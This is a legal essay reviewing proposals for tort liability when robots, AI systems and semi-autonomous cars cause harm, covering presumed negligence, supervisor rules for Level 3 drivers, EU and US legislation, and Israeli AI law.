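Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that courts can already handle robot accidents with *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing itself speaks"), the rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident. The rule comes from an English case of 1863 in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian. Nobody could say what had happened inside, but barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone was careless. Casey treats a robot's software like the inside of that warehouse. The court does not have to read the code, because the robot's sensors have recorded the events around the accident. If the cause is still unknown, the manufacturer can produce evidence in its favor, and otherwise the jury may hold it liable.

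The evidence comes from California, where companies reported at least 120 accidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2014 and September 2018, 86 of them in autonomous mode. By Casey's account, investigators assigned fault every time and blamed the automated system in only two of the 86. That is good evidence for cars, because people generally know what proper driving looks like, but it is less relevant to assistants or security robots, for which courts have few accidents to compare. Casey's argument also depends on good records, which Rachum-Twaig's monitoring duty would require companies to keep, so the two ideas could work together.

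Casey opposes blanket safe harbors, but in response to a different proposal, by the law professor Mark Geistfeld, to free manufacturers from design-defect claims once their vehicles were twice as safe as conventional ones. Casey objects that halving American road deaths from about 40,000 a year would still leave a tragic 20,000, and that manufacturers would have less reason to reduce them further. This objection applies less to Rachum-Twaig's safe harbors, because companies would still have duties after sale and would remain liable if they were careless.

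Ramakrishnan would allow a similar inference in negligence cases about AI. A victim who shows that a model plainly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The malfunction might be conduct that would be a serious crime or tort if a human did it, or a violation of a clear safety expectation. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The victim would only have to show what the system did, whereas Rachum-Twaig's rule requires the victim to find out what safeguards the company had. That is an advantage because Ramakrishnan expects victims to have trouble finding independent experts. Many of the people who understand these systems have worked for the developers or depend on them for access.

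Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, goes further and treats an AI like an employee whose employer is liable for the employee's wrongs. The human principal is liable without fault because they can prevent accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use the AI, while the victim can do none of this. Courts would not have to define adequate monitoring, but they would still have to identify the principal.

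In *Liability for robots I*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) favor combining negligence with strict manufacturer liability. They are concerned with accidents in circumstances a robot's designers did not provide for, such as when a self-driving car is on a street that teenagers use for drag racing. Leaving that fact out of the car's design is not a flaw, but they want manufacturers to have a reason to build cars that learn such facts and share them with other cars. Under the rule in their companion paper, operators and victims are responsible for their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that nobody's negligence caused.

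The rules differ most when the company did everything right. The table assumes this and shows how each rule would apply to the nephew, leaving aside whether courts would compensate his kind of harm.

| Rule | What the nephew must show | Result if the company was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Rachum-Twaig, duties met | The company was careless | He loses |
| Casey | Such a lock-in ordinarily results from negligence or a defect | The company can answer with its own evidence |
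| Ramakrishnan | The robot plainly malfunctioned | The jury decides; in the stronger version the company must prove its care |
| Lior | The company was the robot's principal | The company pays |
| Guerra and colleagues | The robot caused the harm | The manufacturer pays if nobody was negligent |

Rachum-Twaig's rule is the hardest on this victim. He accepts that result because he thinks the law should compensate a loss only when there is a reason to move it to someone else.

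### What legislators have done

The European Union has adopted something close to parts of his plan through products liability law. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI provided over the internet. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after sale if an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, caused it. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

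The directive also answers two of the questions he left open. A court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, but the defendant may rebut the presumption. The claimant can also get help with proof in other situations, such as after an obvious malfunction, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely. Meeting the safety rules does not give the manufacturer general immunity. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, so the nephew would get no compensation for the confinement alone.

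Some of those mandatory requirements resemble the duties Rachum-Twaig proposes. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and design them so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. A missing stop button could therefore help a claimant prove a defect under the directive. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028. In 2022 the Commission also proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

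American legislators have mostly taken other approaches. Ramakrishnan lists a California statute, AB 316, that stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense, and a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would let people sue AI developers under products liability principles. The California law still allows defendants to dispute foreseeability and causation, so it does not remove the main problem Rachum-Twaig identifies.

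The closest American proposal to his safe harbor is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors by AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use with clients, provided the developers publish specified technical information about their systems and keep it current. The protection would not cover recklessness. Rachum-Twaig's safe harbor would instead require monitoring, brakes and patches, and would still let victims prove negligence. The bill did not get out of committee in 2025 and, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

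## His later work on drivers, social robots and Israeli law

Rachum-Twaig's 2020 proposal is mostly about companies. In *Human Liability in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), he and Gadi Perl ask when a driver should pay for a crash that happens while the car is driving itself. Perl works on cyber law at the Hebrew University's Federmann center.

### What the driver has to do

Engineers sort automated driving into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known example. At Level 3, the subject of the article, the car drives itself under limited conditions and a human takes over when necessary. Rachum-Twaig and Perl chose Level 3 because fully autonomous vehicles keep being delayed, and they expect them soon only on specific routes or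 in specific areas.

The driver of a Level 3 car may have nothing to do for an hour and then have a few seconds to work out what is happening and act. According to the paper's abstract, people do this badly because they get tired, lack information about the situation, and rely too much on the system.

The authors also think it is hard to determine under existing law who should pay. They argue that negligence and products liability are difficult to apply because of problems with foreseeability, unpredictable AI decisions and control shared between human and machine. They add that no-fault insurance has its own problems with coverage and premiums.

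This is a change from 2020, when Rachum-Twaig left cars out of his argument, partly because a collision is a foreseeable type of harm, and accepted that no-fault insurance could work for them. His earlier view of foreseeability was right. The difficulty at Level 3 is shared control, which lets the driver and the manufacturer each blame the other.

Even that gap may be smaller than the authors suggest. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that American products liability law already offers a way to divide responsibility between driver and carmaker. Carmakers have used marketing to win the public's trust in automation, so they are badly placed to put all the blame on drivers who trusted it. Robertson is writing about systems that need constant human oversight, but the argument should be stronger at Level 3, where the car is supposed to be driving.

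The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in May 2026 that a US federal meeting on automated vehicles in March had produced no new guidance on dividing fault, and that victims were still bringing product liability claims under state law.

### The supervisor rule

Rachum-Twaig and Perl propose a new legal role for the human, "supervisor". A supervisor's liability would depend on whether the car had supplied adequate alerts and data about the road and its own condition.

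Shany (2023), in *Shared Liability for Semi Autonomous Vehicles*, recommends nearly the same rule in more detail. In Shany's version, the human stops being responsible for the driving the moment the system takes control. The human must then maintain a set level of vigilance, and the manufacturer must provide the data needed to step in effectively. The two proposals probably come from the same work. Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University, leads the digital human rights program that supported the 2025 article, and Perl is a research coordinator there, according to his Hebrew University staff profile, *Gadi Perl*.

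As an example with invented figures, suppose a car is driving itself at 30 meters per second (about 67 miles per hour) toward a truck stopped in its lane. The driver is reading. She needs six seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake, and the car covers 180 meters in that time. It then needs another 75 meters to stop. She can avoid the crash only if the alert comes when the truck is at least 255 meters away, or 8.5 seconds at the car's initial speed.

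- The car warns her at 300 meters that there is a stopped vehicle ahead. She finishes her page and hits the truck. She had enough time and enough information, so she is liable.
- The warning comes at 60 meters, which gives her two seconds. She is not liable, and the truck driver has to look to the manufacturer.
- A chime sounds at 300 meters, but it is the same one the car uses for low washer fluid. She had time, but she did not know what to do with it. A court should find the alert inadequate and excuse her.

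If a clear warning comes at 240 meters, the driver can't stop in time, but braking could reduce her speed when she hits the truck from 30 meters per second to about 13. It is unclear whether that counts as an "effective intervention", in Shany's phrase. A sensible version of the rule would make her pay only for the damage that braking would have prevented.

It is harder to say who is driving in the last few seconds. If she grabs the wheel just before the truck and swerves into a motorcyclist, then on a literal reading of Shany's rule she has taken back control. She would have an ordinary driver's liability, even though she took over only because the car handed her an emergency. The rule needs a grace period after a late handover.

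Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose a state statute with explicit rules for the transfer. It would distinguish four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and specify when the computer or the human has the main responsibility for avoiding harm. They also worry about the victim, because if courts can too easily find the human partly to blame, the complexity of the arrangement could protect a company whose car drove in a way that would be negligent in a person. Comparing the car to a human driver would help the truck driver, since a person who drove into a stopped truck in clear weather would usually be negligent.

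### What happened to presumed negligence

In 2020 Rachum-Twaig devoted only two paragraphs to end-users, and based their liability on what a robot learns from them. The supervisor is instead liable for failing to step in. This is closer to Rachum-Twaig's older duty to use the emergency brake, but the 2025 rule also specifies what the user must know before they can be held at fault for not stopping the machine.

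Presumed negligence does not appear in the abstract of the 2025 article or in Shany's summary, but that does not show that Rachum-Twaig has abandoned it. Both proposals use much the same method, setting a duty in advance so that a court has less to work out after the accident. The stated consequence differs, because in 2020 a company that missed one of its duties would be presumed negligent, whereas in the 2025 abstract bad alerts limit the human's liability. The authors do not say there what the manufacturer then owes.

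This matters to the truck driver in the second case, who would still have to win a negligence or products liability claim if the late alert only excuses the person in the car. The authors think those doctrines work poorly here. The two proposals would fit together easily. A court could treat adequate alerts as a fourth duty, alongside monitoring, brakes and patching, and presume the manufacturer negligent if it failed to provide them.

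### Can anyone supervise a car?

Seven years before he proposed a human supervisor who could be liable, Perl argued that the law cannot make a human supervisor liable for failing to prevent accidents. He was responding to a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. His comment, the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *Several Thoughts Following the Fatal Uber Accident in Tempe* (2018), calls the driver's failure almost inevitable, because she had probably had nothing to do 99 percent of the time. Perl concluded that either a human or a machine should drive, "not both".

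The condition about alerts partly reconciles the two views, because responding to a clear warning is easier than watching an empty road for hours in case the car misses something. But of the three weaknesses in the abstract, the condition directly addresses only the lack of information. An alert may wake a tired driver, but it won't make her react faster. She may also trust the car so much that she assumes it will brake anyway.

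In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin gives examples of such trust. In a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, participants followed a robot that had already malfunctioned instead of taking a clearly marked exit. In 2021 the pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned, and could not recover when the autopilot disengaged. Drivers have far less training than pilots. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls a person in her position a "liability sponge".

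Htin's remedy is closer to Rachum-Twaig's 2020 proposal than to the supervisor rule. If nobody could explain a harm, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognized risk-management standard.

There is some evidence that drivers get better at supervising semi-autonomous vehicles with practice. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, studied people who use Tesla's system. Some found supervising it demanding at first but said it became easier as they learned how it behaves and how to spot early signs of trouble. These are self-reports, so the drivers may have become more comfortable without becoming more competent. The article also cites interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues with 103 Tesla users, some of whom knew how to get around the car's check that their hands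 were on the wheel.

Most of this evidence concerns Level 2 cars or test vehicles, and a Level 3 car should demand less of its driver. But the average driver may not be able to tell a good Level 2 system from a Level 3 one, according to American government guidance that Mukherjee and colleagues quote. Someone who owns a Level 3 car and rents a Level 2 car may wait for a warning that never comes. The supervisor rule would then excuse her inattention in the Level 3 car but expose her to liability for it in the Level 2 car, even though she behaved the same way in both.

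A duty to supply more data would not always help either. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Omeiza and colleagues in which detailed explanations of a car's actions could reveal its errors and make passengers more anxious without making them feel safer. Those passengers did not have to take over, but a driver who has only seconds to react has even less use for detail. Manufacturers should have to show that tired, distracted people can act on an alert in time.

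They would also have to decide which drivers the alert must suit. Perl pointed out in 2018 that older drivers tend to react more slowly, so a duty to supervise may discriminate against them. If the driver in the example needs nine seconds instead of six, she covers 270 meters before braking, and even the early warning at 300 meters comes too late. If the alert were designed for the average driver, she would be liable for a crash she could not have avoided.

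Finally, courts would need records. Since 2017, Germany has required cars with this kind of automation to store data when control passes between the driver and the system, or when the system asks the driver to take over. Such a log would show when the alert sounded, but not what the driver was looking at. A camera inside the car could show that, but Perl called the one in the Uber car a severe invasion of privacy and doubted that it was very useful as evidence. A log of alerts, braking and steering would be enough for all three cases above.

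### Should robots follow social norms?

Drivers also rely on social norms that are not in any traffic code, such as letting someone merge or waving a pedestrian across. In *Robots in a Civilized Society* (2024), a book chapter, Rachum-Twaig and the legal scholar Ohad Somech consider whether the law should require robots to follow such norms. They discuss how the mass introduction of social robots may affect existing norms, classify the ways people and robots interact, and offer a framework for deciding when and to what extent the law should impose a norm.

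Both men had worked on the subject before with the German law professor Eric Hilgendorf. The Volkswagen Foundation funded the project, according to the AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Contextualizing Robot Behavior* (2020). In that short piece, Rachum-Twaig argues that robots should behave differently with people than with one another. Robots that always act as super-efficient agents with unlimited information will put people at a disadvantage. But if they always act like humans, there is little point in using them where only robots are present.

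Rachum-Twaig, Somech and Hilgendorf gave three examples of where this might lead. Self-driving cars might work best on roads closed to human drivers, where they could drive in ways no person could. Customer service programs might learn the nuances of human behavior for talking to customers and use other standards for tasks that involve no people. Automated financial advisers also deal with people, but for a purpose the researchers call strictly instrumental, so they might need another set of rules.

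The first example is the most persuasive. Cars following each other a meter apart at high speed would terrify a human driver in the next lane, but they would bother nobody on a driverless road. Such a road would also remove the need for a supervisor, at least until the exit. The financial adviser is a doubtful case because a client who wants to sell everything after a bad week may need an adviser who notices the panic and slows things down, which takes manners as much as calculation.

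Requiring robots to follow norms could also lead them to copy bad ones, for example if call center staff habitually make refunds sound harder to get than they are. The researchers therefore planned to identify existing norms through surveys and experiments, then assess separately whether each was desirable, considering its effects and the robot's purpose. For customer service, they planned to ask managers, employees and customers, who would probably have different views on how staff describe refunds.

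### Israeli AI law

In *Legal Implications of AI in Israel* (2024), Rachum-Twaig and Amit Dat, a partner at the same law firm, described Israeli AI law as of July 2024 as a patchwork of rules for particular sectors. Israel then had no general AI statute and no legal definition of AI, and the Ministry of Justice and the Israel Innovation Authority had indicated that no general law was planned. Judges would apply existing laws to AI case by case. Dat and Rachum-Twaig expected this approach to continue, with later changes likely to mirror those in the United States and the European Union.

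Some of the laws they list bear on harms that worried Rachum-Twaig in 2020. The Protection of Privacy Law of 1981 applies to AI systems that use personal data, so the owner of an assistant that leaks secrets would naturally start there. Anti-discrimination laws may apply to a biased recruiting tool. The list offers less to a user whose assistant loses their savings in bad trades. The Consumer Protection Law prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, which would help if the company had oversold the assistant but not if the assistant was just bad at trading.

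Dat and Rachum-Twaig write that Israeli lawyers are responsible for the quality of their work whatever tools they use, including AI. Unlike the supervisor rule, this responsibility does not depend on the information the tool gave them. That is reasonable, because a lawyer can spend an afternoon checking a draft, far longer than a driver has to check a truck.

They also advise companies to settle by contract who is liable for an AI product across its supply chain. Such a contract does not bind an injured third party, and their list of relevant laws omits tort law.

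In Israel, a special statute replaces ordinary tort law for road injuries. Drivers are liable for bodily injury regardless of fault, compulsory insurance covers them, and a public fund pays when there is no insurance. A pedestrian hit during a botched handover would not normally have to prove that the driver was careless or that the alert came late. Those questions would matter mainly for property damage, which ordinary tort law still covers.

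The statute does assume that the car has a driver. In 2021 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation on who should be liable when a computer is driving, and whether an emergency driver in the car should be. The supervisor rule could raise the same problem even with someone behind the wheel. If the law treats that person as only a supervisor, it would also have to define who counts as the driver, or the pedestrian could lose a claim that is simple today.
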